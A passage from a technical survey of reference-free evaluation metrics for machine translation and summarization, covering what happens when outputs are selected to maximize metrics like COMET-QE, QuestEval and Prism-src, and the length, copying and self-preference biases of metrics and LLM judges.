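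Choosing the candidate with the highest score raised BLEU on the 2018 test sets in all four directions:

| Direction | BLEU before reranking | BLEU after reranking |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 49.60 | 51.13 |
| English to German | 49.27 | 50.63 |
| Russian to English | 38.96 | 40.16 |
| English to Russian | 38.59 | 39.53 |

Selecting by a reference-free score can therefore improve a reference-based one, even when the candidates come from a strong system. This is probably because Ng and colleagues tuned the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to give the highest BLEU on earlier test sets, so references influenced the score even though it used none during translation. COMET-QE was trained on human ratings, so its selections could differ from the ones BLEU favours without being worse. People would have to read both to judge whether they are worse.

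### Limits of the experiment

The translation results come from one collection of test sets and from systems built in 2019. COMET-QE was tested in only four translation directions, all with candidates from one developer. Rei and colleagues' training data included ratings from WMT 2019, so COMET-QE had probably learned from ratings of other translations of the same sentences. That could have made it more reliable on this test than on new text.

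The experiment's most important gap is that nobody rated the optimized translations. Deutsch and colleagues wanted human ratings, but a fair comparison would have required rating the other systems' translations again, which they considered too expensive. They used BLEURT, BLEU and BERTScore instead, so the experiment shows only that reference-free and reference-based metrics disagree. The mistranslated idiom shows that Prism-src is sometimes the metric that is wrong, but there is no comparable example for COMET-QE. Later studies of newer metrics did collect human ratings of the selected translations.

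## The QuestEval case: summaries chosen to maximize a reference-free score

Deutsch and colleagues also searched for the summaries that score highest on QuestEval. Summaries are harder to score than translations because a summary leaves out most of its source, and two competent writers may leave out different things. Without a reference, a metric has to estimate which facts matter and check that the summary gets them right. QuestEval (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) does both by generating questions and answering them. *QFS-Composer* (2026), which presents a summarization pipeline for less-resourced languages, still describes QuestEval among the question-based ways to evaluate a summary.

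### How QuestEval scores a summary

QuestEval uses one neural network to write questions and another to answer them. Scialom and colleagues built both by training the language model T5 on questions that people had written about Wikipedia and news articles. To turn a text into questions, the program treats every noun and name in it as an answer and writes a question for each. It discards any question that the answering network gets wrong when given the same text. The answering network also estimates the probability that a text doesn't contain the answer.

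The program first generates questions from the summary and answers them from the document. This tests whether the document supports the summary, and it gives a precision:

precision = (1/*n*) Σ F1(answer from the document, answer from the summary)

Here *n* is the number of questions, and F1 measures the word overlap between two answers. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no words.

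Next, the program generates questions from the document and tries to answer them from the summary. This tests how much of the document the summary covers, and it gives a recall:

recall = Σ *w*(*q*) × (1 − P(the summary has no answer to *q*)) / Σ *w*(*q*)

Both sums run over all the questions from the document, and *w*(*q*) is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how important question *q* is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of the two. A summary with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 scores 0.45.

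One of the paper's examples is a news story about a guard who slipped at Buckingham Palace. A false summary places the Changing of the Guard at St James's Palace. When a question from this summary asks where the ceremony took place, the document's answer and the summary's answer share only the word "Palace", so F1 is 0.4. But in the recall part, the false summary gets full credit for the same question, because recall measures only whether the summary contains some answer. Scialom and colleagues accepted this because F1 can give a low score to a correct answer that uses different words. For example, "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" have an F1 of 0.

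The weights come from a third network, the *weighter*, trained on CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news articles with editors' bullet-point highlights as reference summaries. Scialom and colleagues generated questions from each article and labelled a question important if the answering network could find an answer in the highlights. The weighter then learned to predict that label from the article alone. QuestEval therefore needs no reference to score a summary, but its estimate of what matters comes from thousands of human references in the house style of two news sites.

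In tests on single summaries, QuestEval's average correlation with expert ratings was 0.335. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, reached 0.118 with one reference and 0.222 with eleven. QuestEval's precision alone correlated at 0.465 with ratings of factual consistency but only 0.222 with ratings of relevance, meaning how well the summary selects important content. Recall alone correlated at 0.305 with consistency and 0.376 with relevance. The learned weights raised the full metric's correlation with relevance slightly, from 0.375 to 0.392. That still leaves about 85% of the variance in relevance ratings unexplained, so a search for high scores can exploit large errors in the metric.

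### REALSumm and SummEval

Deutsch and colleagues compared their optimized summaries with two existing collections of machine summaries. Each collection covers 100 articles from the CNN/DailyMail test set and includes human scores.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) built REALSumm from the output of 25 systems that were among the top scorers of their time. Eleven are *extractive* systems, which copy sentences from the article, and 14 are *abstractive* systems, which write new text. To get human scores, the researchers split each reference into short facts, about 10.5 on average. For each summary, four crowd workers marked which of these facts they could infer from it.

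For a football report, the facts included "Bayern Munich won 6 - 1" and "Thomas Muller led the celebrations using a megaphone". A summary by the abstractive system BART contained 7 of the 13 facts. It lost points for omitting the megaphone and could gain none for anything missing from the reference, however important. REALSumm's human scores therefore measure agreement with one reference, as ROUGE does, except that people compare meaning instead of counting matching words.

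*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) has ratings of summaries from 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The raters could see the article, so their scores depend much less on the reference, though the reference was among the summaries they rated. The crowd workers' and experts' average scores were almost uncorrelated, and Fabbri and colleagues based their analysis on the experts' scores.

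### Choosing sentences greedily

Like COMET-QE, QuestEval can't guide beam search, so Deutsch and colleagues restricted the search to extractive summaries. They started with an empty summary, tried adding each sentence of the document in turn, and kept the one that raised the QuestEval score most, repeating this until the summary had *k* sentences. This search is called *greedy* because it never revisits an earlier choice.

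For an article of 30 sentences and *k* = 3, the greedy search scores 30 + 29 + 28 = 87 summaries, whereas trying every combination would mean scoring 4,060. The summary it finds probably scores only slightly below the best one. If recall were the sum of the weights of the answered questions and precision were constant, a standard result on coverage problems would guarantee that the greedy summary reaches at least 63% of the best possible recall, and it usually does much better.

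The following invented document has four sentences:

1. The city council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge.
2. Engineers found cracks in two of its piers during an inspection in March.
3. The mayor, Ana Ruiz, said repairs would cost 4 million euros and take until October.
4. Buses on route 12 will use the ring road.

Suppose QuestEval generates eight questions from it, with these weights:

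| Question | Weight | Answered by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| What will the council close? | 0.9 | 1 |
| When did the council vote? | 0.3 | 1 |
| What did engineers find? | 0.7 | 2 |
| When was the inspection? | 0.2 | 2 |
| How much will repairs cost? | 0.6 | 3 |
| When will repairs end? | 0.6 | 3 |
| Who is the mayor? | 0.4 | 3 |
| Which road will buses use? | 0.3 | 4 |

The weights add up to 4.0. Every sentence comes from the document, so we assume a precision of 1, which makes the score 2 × recall / (1 + recall). The search takes sentence 3 first because it alone has a recall of 1.6/4.0 = 0.40 and scores 0.57, compared with 0.46 for sentence 1, 0.37 for sentence 2 and 0.14 for sentence 4. Adding sentence 1 raises the score to 0.82, compared with 0.77 for sentence 2 and 0.64 for sentence 4. With *k* = 2, the search stops with sentences 1 and 3.

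The summary gives the mayor's name and the cost but doesn't mention the cracks, the reason the bridge is closing. Sentence 3 won the first round because it answers three fairly important questions, though neither of the two most important ones. Suppose the editor's highlight was "Mill Street bridge to close after engineers found cracks". The table compares three summaries by QuestEval, ROUGE-2 recall and ROUGE-2 F1, which also accounts for the share of the summary's word pairs that occur in the reference.

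| Summary | QuestEval | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1 and 3 (greedy choice) | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Sentences 1 and 2 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Council to close Mill Street bridge after engineers found cracks | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

QuestEval ranks the three summaries in the opposite order to ROUGE-2. The greedy choice scores lower on ROUGE-2 than sentences 1 and 2 because it contains the wrong facts. Sentences 1 and 2 score lower than the short summary mainly because they are long, which lowers F1 far more than recall.

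### High on QuestEval, low on ROUGE-2

On both REALSumm and SummEval, the greedy summaries had a higher QuestEval score than any system in the collection. Deutsch and colleagues report that the summaries' ROUGE-2 scores were among the lowest on REALSumm.

Deutsch and colleagues made twelve comparisons, using two kinds of search, two datasets and three metrics (ROUGE, BERTScore and QAEval). The ROUGE-2 result is the only one they describe individually, and they show the others as plots. They give it as their example of a poor result, so some of the others were probably less extreme. A rank near the bottom is also easier to get on REALSumm than on SummEval, because Bhandari and colleagues included only top-scoring systems in REALSumm. SummEval has several weaker abstractive systems, so the same ROUGE-2 score would probably rank higher there.

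Of the three reference-based metrics, QAEval is the most similar to QuestEval. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) describes QAEval, which generates a question for each noun phrase in the reference, answers the questions from the candidate, and reports the share of correct answers. Unlike QuestEval, QAEval takes its questions only from the reference and does not measure precision, so it does not penalize a long summary for its extra sentences. In the paper's tests on SummEval's 16 systems, QAEval had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the experts' relevance scores, compared with 0.60 for ROUGE-2. A low QAEval score would therefore be better evidence that the greedy summaries contain the wrong facts than a low ROUGE-2 score would. If the summaries scored low on ROUGE-2 but well on QAEval, that would suggest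 that their length and wording had lowered the ROUGE-2 score.

The other kind of search was QE reranking, with candidate summaries from BART. The selected summaries also scored higher on QuestEval than every system in both collections. They probably scored much higher on ROUGE-2 than the greedy ones, because BART is a strong system. In the SummEval paper's table, it has the fourth-highest ROUGE-2 of 25 sets of summaries.

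In *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking*, Pernes, Mendes and Martins (2022) give exact figures for a similar test with eight BART candidates per article. They also trained a small network to imitate QuestEval's ranking, because QuestEval took 115 times as long to compute. They used CNN/DailyMail and XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

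| How the summary was chosen | CNN/DailyMail: QuestEval | CNN/DailyMail: ROUGE-2 | XSum: QuestEval | XSum: ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART's usual output | 43.28 | 20.75 | 28.27 | 19.42 |
| Network imitating QuestEval | 44.27 | 21.13 | 29.89 | 19.42 |
| QuestEval itself | 45.74 | 20.99 | 32.28 | 19.33 |

Choosing summaries by QuestEval raised their QuestEval scores by 2.5 points on CNN/DailyMail and 4.0 on XSum, but hardly changed their ROUGE-2 scores on either dataset. A summary can therefore score well on both metrics when all the candidates come from a competent summarizer. The poor result on REALSumm came from a much wider search, in which any set of *k* sentences was a candidate.

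On CNN/DailyMail, the imitating network achieved only 40% of the QuestEval gain, but its choices scored slightly better than those made using QuestEval itself on ROUGE-2 and all five other metrics that Pernes and colleagues report, two of which measure factual consistency. This may be because the network learned only the regular patterns in QuestEval's rankings and avoided many of its errors on individual summaries.

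### Why the greedy summaries score low on ROUGE-2

Copying sentences from the document almost guarantees high precision, because the document nearly always contains the same answer, in the same words, to a question about a copied sentence. Precision falls slightly when the answering network finds a different answer elsewhere in the article, but this leaves little room for improvement. The search therefore raises the score mainly through recall, and each new sentence adds some coverage. QuestEval doesn't penalize length, and the only limit is *k* sentences, so the search should favour long sentences full of names and figures, like sentence 3 in the example.

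Results for SummaQA, the earlier metric that Scialom and colleagues extended to get QuestEval's recall, support this. In the SummEval paper's table of automatic scores, extractive systems have the six highest SummaQA scores. REFRESH scores highest, and its summaries are the longest of any system's, averaging 115 words. By ROUGE-2, it ranks only sixth of the eight extractive systems. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) also reports signs that reference-free summary metrics partly track length and word overlap.

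The search may also select sentences that score well because the answering network makes mistakes. Recall depends on that network's estimate of whether a summary contains an answer, and such estimates are unreliable. QAEval's answering network, a different model, had an F1 score of 92.0 for recognizing answerable questions in its original Wikipedia test, but only 75.3 on CNN/DailyMail summaries. A search for the highest score among dozens of possible sentences will tend to find some that get credit for questions they don't answer.

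All of this would make the greedy summaries worse. But ROUGE-2 might also rate them too harshly, because the highlights are short and a copied sentence includes many words that no highlight contains. In SummEval, for example, LEAD-3 copies the first three sentences of the article. Its summaries average 87 words, compared with 62 for BART's, and it ranks 22nd of the 25 sets of summaries on ROUGE-2. But the experts gave it the highest fluency score of any system, a coherence score within 0.02 points of the best, and a relevance score of 4.14, compared with 4.27 for the best system.

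How much this matters for the greedy summaries depends on the value of *k* and on whether Deutsch and colleagues used ROUGE-2 recall or F1, neither of which they specify. Long sentences would lower F1 considerably. Extra words can't lower recall, so a low rank under recall would mean that the summaries contain few of the reference's word pairs.

REALSumm's extractive systems help separate the two effects. They also copy sentences, so copying should lower their scores about as much. If the greedy summaries were among the lowest of 25 systems, at most a few of the 11 extractive systems can have scored lower. Most extractive systems did better by copying different sentences, so the choice of sentences must explain part of the gap.

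This control is only partial, because the other systems had an advantage. Developers commonly train extractive systems on labels from the same greedy search, but with ROUGE against the reference as the score instead of QuestEval. Such systems learn to pick the sentences that tend to score well on ROUGE in CNN/DailyMail articles. The greedy summaries also benefited indirectly from the references, through the weighter, but much less. LEAD-3 would have been a more neutral comparison because it involves no training, but REALSumm doesn't include it. The greedy summaries may also have been longer than those of the other extractive systems.

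### What human ratings could add

Neither ROUGE-2 nor QuestEval shows whether the greedy summaries are bad. They might omit the article's main point, as in the bridge example, or resemble LEAD-3 and read well despite a low score. As with the translations, Deutsch and colleagues had no human ratings of the optimized summaries because of the cost, though REALSumm's protocol was fairly cheap. Bhandari and colleagues paid workers $0.15 to rate an extractive summary and $0.20 to rate an abstractive one. If each of the four workers received that amount, the pay for rating all 25 systems and the greedy summaries would have been about $1,840.

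Because those ratings count facts from the reference, they would have shown whether the greedy summaries lost points through wording or through missing facts, but not whether the facts that the search selected instead were equally important. Determining that would take raters who judge relevance against the article, as SummEval's experts did.

Raters would also need to check whether the selected sentences make sense together. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people examine 1,600 extractive summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, some of them from REALSumm. They found problems in 30.3% of the summaries, such as a pronoun with no clear referent or a misleading connection between sentences. In one article, an Indian army team plans to clean up rubbish that climbers have left on Mount Everest. A summary left out the sentences about the rubbish, so the team seemed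 to be going because most climbers fail to reach the top.

QuestEval had little or no correlation with these human judgments, so maximizing it through greedy search would have done little or nothing to prevent such gaps. LEAD-3, which keeps neighbouring sentences together, had the fewest problems. The two systems with the most problems chose their text to maximize ROUGE against the reference. Picking scattered sentences for a high score therefore seems risky with a reference-based metric as well.

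The closest human evidence on metric-selected summaries comes from Pernes and colleagues, who used metrics other than QuestEval for this test. They trained a network to choose among BART's candidate summaries by a combined score for factual consistency and relevance. Two linguists then compared the chosen summaries with BART's usual output on 30 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. On CNN/DailyMail, they judged the chosen summary more relevant in 30% of comparisons and the usual output more relevant in 18%, with the rest tied. On XSum, they saw almost no difference in relevance or consistency. Selection by a metric did no visible harm, but the test was small and the network chose from only eight candidates.

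The same linguists compared the selected XSum summaries with those of another system, CLIFF. The selected summary scored higher on the consistency metric for 22 of the 30 articles, but the linguists more often preferred CLIFF's for consistency, by 27% to 10%. In one article, a soldier who survived an avalanche was in a coma. CLIFF's summary reported this correctly and scored 81.5, while the selected summary reported that the soldier "has been declared dead" and scored 85.7.

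## What reference-free metrics reward besides quality

Researchers can learn much about a metric without optimizing it by checking which features of existing texts go with high scores. If a metric gives extra credit for copying or brevity, for example, optimizing it will tend to produce copied or short texts.

### Machine text and human text

Deutsch and colleagues scored both the human references and the systems' outputs. Under QuestEval, nearly all the systems in SummEval and REALSumm scored higher than the reference summaries. Under Prism-src, many systems scored higher than the human translations, and for German to English only one system scored lower. This happened less with COMET-QE.

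Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the training data is responsible. Prism's network was trained on the same kind of data as the competing translation systems, and QuestEval's weighter was trained on CNN/DailyMail, as were the summarization systems. Models trained on the same data tend to produce similar text and make similar mistakes, so the patterns that raise a metric's score may be more common in system output than in human writing. COMET-QE was trained on human ratings, including some of human translations, which may have reduced the problem. They did not test this explanation, for instance by training a metric on different data.

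For Prism-src, part of the gap would probably remain even with perfect training data. Suppose its network gave every translation exactly the probability that a professional translator would write it. A system with beam search looks for the most probable translation, while a translator sometimes picks an equally good but less common wording. The typical human translation would still score lower than the system's output.

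These results count less against a metric when the references are poor. SummEval's experts rated the CNN/DailyMail highlights below the leading systems' summaries, so QuestEval's scores for them may be partly correct. The translation result is harder to defend, because human translations were rated above the output of every machine system in the MQM study.

Training metrics on human ratings doesn't always solve the problem. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a later finding by Deutsch and other co-authors that metrics trained mainly on machine translations often give human translations lower scores. Human translations vary more in vocabulary and structure than the texts these metrics were trained on.

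### Using the metric's own best output as a reference

If a metric contains a hidden generation model, systems whose outputs resemble that model's should score well. To test this, Deutsch and colleagues used the highest-scoring output their searches found for each source as a pseudo-reference and compared every system's output with it, using an ordinary reference-based metric. They correlated these similarity scores with the systems' reference-free scores. The table gives the average correlation and the lowest for any language pair or dataset.

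| Reference-free metric and search | Similarity measured by | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism-src, direct optimization | BERTScore | 0.95 | 0.80 (English to Russian) |
| Prism-src, direct optimization | BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.16 (French to German) |
| Prism-src, direct optimization | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.47 (French to German) |
| COMET-QE, reranking | BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.84 (English to Russian) |
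| COMET-QE, reranking | BLEURT | 0.83 | 0.61 (English to Russian) |
| QuestEval, greedy search | QAEval | 0.88 | 0.86 (SummEval) |
| QuestEval, greedy search | BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.62 (SummEval) |
| QuestEval, reranking | BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.19 (SummEval) |

Deutsch and colleagues conclude that scoring with a reference-free metric is roughly equivalent to scoring against a machine-made reference. A system that improves on this pseudo-reference would then lose points for differing from it. They base this conclusion mainly on the strongest correlations, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88. It is less secure for QuestEval, where the correlation depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

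Some correlation between Prism-src scores and BERTScore similarity to Prism-src's own best output is expected anyway, because a good system will tend to do well on both. But in 13 of the 16 language pairs that Agrawal and colleagues list, Prism-src correlates less with human ratings of the same systems than with this similarity. They left out systems with outlying human scores, which can lower a correlation. However, they left out none for English to Czech, where the correlation is 0.865 with human ratings and 1.00 with similarity. Prism-src's ranking of these systems therefore seems to follow similarity to its own translations more closely than it follows quality.

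Agrawal and colleagues had earlier looked for harm from such a bias and found no evidence of it. They translated the test sets with their larger version of Prism's network and used BLEU to measure how similar each competing system's output was to these translations. For each language pair, they took the most similar and least similar systems and compared the metric's ranking of them with the human ranking. A bias would place the most similar system too high and the least similar one too low, but the metric ranked each kind of system sometimes too high and sometimes too low. They suggest this is because the network, trained on 39 languages, produces translations unlike those of most competitors. Most of the systems that differed even more from the rest were online services or rule-based programs.

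Deutsch and colleagues address the apparent conflict between the two results by replying that the bias exists and that Agrawal and colleagues merely found no evidence that it damaged the rankings. Both can be true if the better systems also happened to produce translations closer to Prism's, because rewarding similarity would then put the systems in roughly the right order.

How each study measured similarity probably matters too. If Prism-src ranked systems purely by similarity, it would always put the most similar system first. Agrawal and colleagues found cases where it ranked the most similar system by BLEU too low, so BLEU must miss part of the similarity that the metric rewards. Their test also used only two systems per language pair, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias.

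Neither study shows that the bias would stay harmless if developers started optimizing for the metric. The 2019 competitors were not optimized for Prism-src, and none was especially close to it, unlike the directly optimized translations.

The same worry now applies to some reference-based evaluation. WMT (2026) told participants in its evaluation task that any references would be machine translations, either edited by people or selected and reviewed automatically. A metric that uses such a reference may favor systems similar to the one that produced the reference.

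### Copying, predictable wording and length

Durmus and colleagues looked for simpler explanations of high scores. They call a feature a *spurious correlate* if it correlates with human ratings in the usual test data but not in a carefully chosen test set. A metric that relies on such a feature will look accurate on the usual data and fail on the chosen set.

For summaries, the study covered two metrics of faithfulness, meaning whether the article supports what the summary states. FactCC's developers trained it on article sentences that they had altered automatically. DAE checks each grammatical relation between words in the summary against the article. The suspected spurious correlate was *density*, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Copied passages are rarely false, so density is a reasonable first guess at faithfulness. But it can't separate a true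 summary from a false one if both copy equally little.

On SummEval's 16 systems, DAE's scores for individual summaries correlated at 0.38 with human ratings and 0.76 with density. For FactCC, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.59. Density alone correlated with human ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC did.

Durmus and colleagues then tested how often each measure ranked two systems in the same order as the human ratings. They tested all pairs of systems, then only pairs within a group of better systems, which copied little but had faithfulness ratings above 4.5 out of 5.

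| Measure | All pairs ranked correctly | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| FactCC rebuilt on a newer language model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| Rebuilt FactCC with adversarial training | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Both metrics did worse than chance on the better systems, with error rates above 60%. Developers would want to compare exactly these systems, and an overall accuracy near 80% hides the failure.

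The last row of the table shows a partial remedy. Durmus and colleagues added a second network, trained to predict a summary's density from the metric's internal representation. They then trained the representation to make density harder to predict while keeping it useful for predicting faithfulness. The correlation with density fell to 0.28, and accuracy on the better systems rose from 27.7% to 59.2%. This is strong evidence that density was causing errors, because the two rebuilt versions differ only in this added training. But 59% is not much better than chance, and removing one known shortcut doesn't prevent a metric from relying on others.

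Length and predictable wording had a similar influence in dialogue, where a metric scores a chatbot's reply to the preceding conversation. On one of three datasets, a simple combination of reply length and perplexity agreed with human ratings significantly better than any trained metric. The strongest metric, USL-H, had a correlation of 0.32 with human ratings on that dataset and 0.36 with length alone. On another dataset, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.51. Length and perplexity are both computed without the preceding conversation, so a developer could raise a score that tracks them with replies that ignore what the user wrote.

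### Length bias in newer translation metrics

Zhang and colleagues tested more recent translation metrics for length effects. In one experiment, they joined up to five consecutive segments from documents that professionals had translated and then thoroughly revised. Each longer passage added only correct text, but all six metrics scored five-segment passages lower than single segments in all ten language pairs. On a 100-point scale where a minor error costs 4 points, scores dropped by 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24-QE, 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi and up to 13.5 for Qwen3-8B, a language model they prompted to mark errors. Zhang and colleagues consider the drop too large to be explained by the greater chance of small mistakes in longer texts. Scores dropped less for a version of MetricX-24 that also used a reference.

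This penalty has little direct effect on reranking, because all the candidates translate the same source. The second experiment is closer to reranking. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rephrase translations and kept 1,759 pairs, each with a shorter and a longer version that two professional annotators independently judged equal in quality. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each metric scored the shorter version higher, with ties counted as half. An unbiased metric would have a value of 50%.

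| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted | 40.6% | 42.2% |

Each direction has at most about 900 pairs, so chance can easily move these averages by two or three points. The clear cases are MetricX-24-QE for translations from English and CometKiwi for translations into English, which favor shorter versions, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which favors longer ones. Choosing between two equally good translations of a single sentence by length does no harm. But a system trained on many such choices may learn to write shorter or longer translations without making them better.

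Zhang and colleagues attribute MetricX-24-QE's penalty on long passages to a shortage of long, error-free examples in the training data. Retraining the metric to predict errors per unit of length reduced the penalty on passages of more than three segments. Larger versions of the model didn't reliably reduce the preference for shorter translations, which suggests that increasing model size won't fix the problem without better data.

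### Omissions and additions

A translation can also be shorter because it leaves something out. *AskQE* (2025) reports two reference-free metrics' scores for translations with deliberate changes. For English to Spanish, MetricX-QE, where lower is better, gave 3.3 to translations with a harmless synonym and 3.5 to those with a critical omission. Critical additions scored only 2.5, while changes to the meaning of existing text scored 6.5. French results were similar. In Hindi, omissions scored clearly worse than synonyms, at 4.6 and 3.2, so the weakness varies by language.

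If these figures are typical, reranking by MetricX-QE would usually reject a translation that contradicts the source. But it could easily rank a translation that drops a clause above a complete one with unusual wording.

Language models may have particular trouble with omissions, because finding one means noticing something that isn't there. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested this outside translation, on lists of acceptable answers with items wrongly added or removed. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were six to seven times better at finding additions than omissions. GPT-5.1 seemed almost as good at finding both, but it also proposed changes to more than half of the error-free lists. When its results on one type of list were corrected for these false alarms, it detected additions 28 percentage points above chance and omissions only 4 points above.

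Two papers on WMT's 2026 conference program, as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, concern the same weakness. Maksim Silchenko's *QEbreak at WMT26* is a preregistered audit of whether translation metrics treat omissions and additions differently. *Obligatory Slots*, by Thavarasa, Thevakumar and Sukumar, concerns distinctions that the source leaves open. According to its title, a translation can drop these without penalty under reference-free evaluation.

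English "you", for example, doesn't show whether the speaker is being formal, but German requires a choice between *du* and *Sie*. A metric that compares the translation only with the English sentence has little basis for penalizing the wrong one. A reference would provide a basis, though not always a correct one. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) points out that a reference records one translator's choice, and that penalizing every other reading confuses faithfulness to the source with agreement with that translator.

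Other errors are hard to detect because most of the sentence is right. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) compares metric scores with human ratings and reports that automatic metrics tend to favor literal translations and give surprisingly high scores when only the key word is wrong. The hangover translated as a cat is one such error. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that every metric it tested scored a proper translation higher than scrambled words or a translation of some other text. But the metrics often missed wrong tenses, wrong titles and words translated in their modern sense, and none was reliable for every type of error.

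### Language models that judge their own output

A language model may be used to grade translations or summaries that it wrote itself. Researchers call a tendency to favor one's own output *self-preference*. The situation resembles Prism-src scoring the output of Prism's network, except that a prompted judge's score isn't simply the probability it assigns to the text.

A judge model's preference for its own output is hard to measure, because a strong model's output may deserve a higher score. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this correction is not enough. A model often gives a bad answer because the question is hard for it, and then it may also struggle to tell which of two answers is better, so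 it will sometimes pick its own bad answer by guessing.

To separate guessing from bias, one study took cases in which the judge model's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model. It defined self-preference as how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own answer than for the replacement. The study covered 16 models and nine datasets, including news summaries and German to English translation. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant under the new measure.

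The remaining effect varies greatly. In a reading test, one Qwen model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30%, which was 6.5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. On general instructions, a Gemma model gave its own inferior answers a probability of 43.5%, and 22.9 points of that remained after the correction. Results for summaries also differ by model. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favorably than other evaluators did, while Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own.

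*MITRA-Swarm* (2026) describes a system for translating classical texts that includes a language model to judge translations. In all 12 test conditions, this internal judge scored the system's output 1.9 to 6.8 MQM points higher than a separate judge did. The paper attributes the gap to self-preference, but the internal judge may simply be more lenient. If the system also used the internal judge's scores to choose its output, selection alone would inflate them. A more basic problem is that in 96.4% of cases, the judge's stated total differed from the total implied by the errors it had marked, by 16 points on average.

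Self-preference matters most when a judge compares different systems and one of them uses the judge's own model. In reranking, the candidates often all come from a single model, so a bonus for that model's output would be about the same for each and would hardly change the choice. A length bias or a failure to penalize omissions would still affect the choice.

A reference can help a judge with questions that are too hard for it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found in tests on question answering that judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. With high-quality references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human raters better than the much stronger GPT-4o did with machine-made references.

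## How far reference-based scores can be trusted as the check

When Prism-src ranks a translation first and BLEURT ranks it as average, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A reference-based score can be wrong because the reference is poor or unusual, or because the metric compares the translation with the reference badly.

### What a single reference misses

Most translation test sets have one reference per source, although a source usually has many good translations. Human translators also often keep the word order and sentence structure of the source, which produces what linguists call *translationese*. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, argue that such references favor systems that translate in the same style and penalize more natural wording. In one of their examples, the ordinary German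 translation of the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" keeps the English order. A good paraphrase reverses the order, so that the problems of Harlem's churches silence the bells, and it shares few word sequences with the ordinary translation.

To measure the effect, they had linguists paraphrase the references for WMT's 2019 English to German test set as much as possible without changing the meaning. BLEU's rank correlation with human ratings of the 22 competing systems rose from 0.72 with the original reference to 0.79 with the paraphrase. Ignoring ties, this means BLEU put about 24 of the 231 pairs of systems in the wrong order instead of about 32. The paraphrases were more useful even though raters considered them slightly less accurate (81.8 out of 100, compared with 85.3 for the originals). Using two ordinary translations together as references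 raised the correlation only to 0.75, probably because both had the same translationese style.

This bias is unlikely to explain the low BLEU scores of translations that maximize Prism-src. If Prism-src favors literal translations, as the "man and mouse" example suggests, then a literal reference would make their BLEU scores too high.

### News highlights as references

The usual references for summaries are worse, because nobody wrote them as complete summaries. In CNN/DailyMail, they are editors' highlights, and in XSum, they are the articles' opening sentences, which the dataset's developers removed from the articles.

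Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowd workers rate the references for 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, along with summaries from language models in up to 18 settings. On CNN/DailyMail, the references averaged 3.94 out of 5 for relevance and 3.20 for coherence. Of the 18 sets of machine summaries, 14 scored higher on relevance and 15 on coherence. An early instruction-following version of GPT-3 had the highest relevance score, 4.60, and averaged 4.15 for coherence. On XSum, the workers judged only 37% of the references faithful to the article, compared with 97% of that model's summaries, probably because XSum's references are the articles' opening sentences, which often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

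One CNN/DailyMail reference, for an article about a £140,000 handbag, begins with a "rare tote" and doesn't name the brand, Hermes, until the last sentence. People can write better summaries. When Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers to summarize some of the articles, raters judged their summaries about as good as the best language model's.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), human labelers significantly preferred an article's first three sentences to its CNN/DailyMail reference summary. The low ROUGE-2 rank of LEAD-3, which copies those sentences, is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

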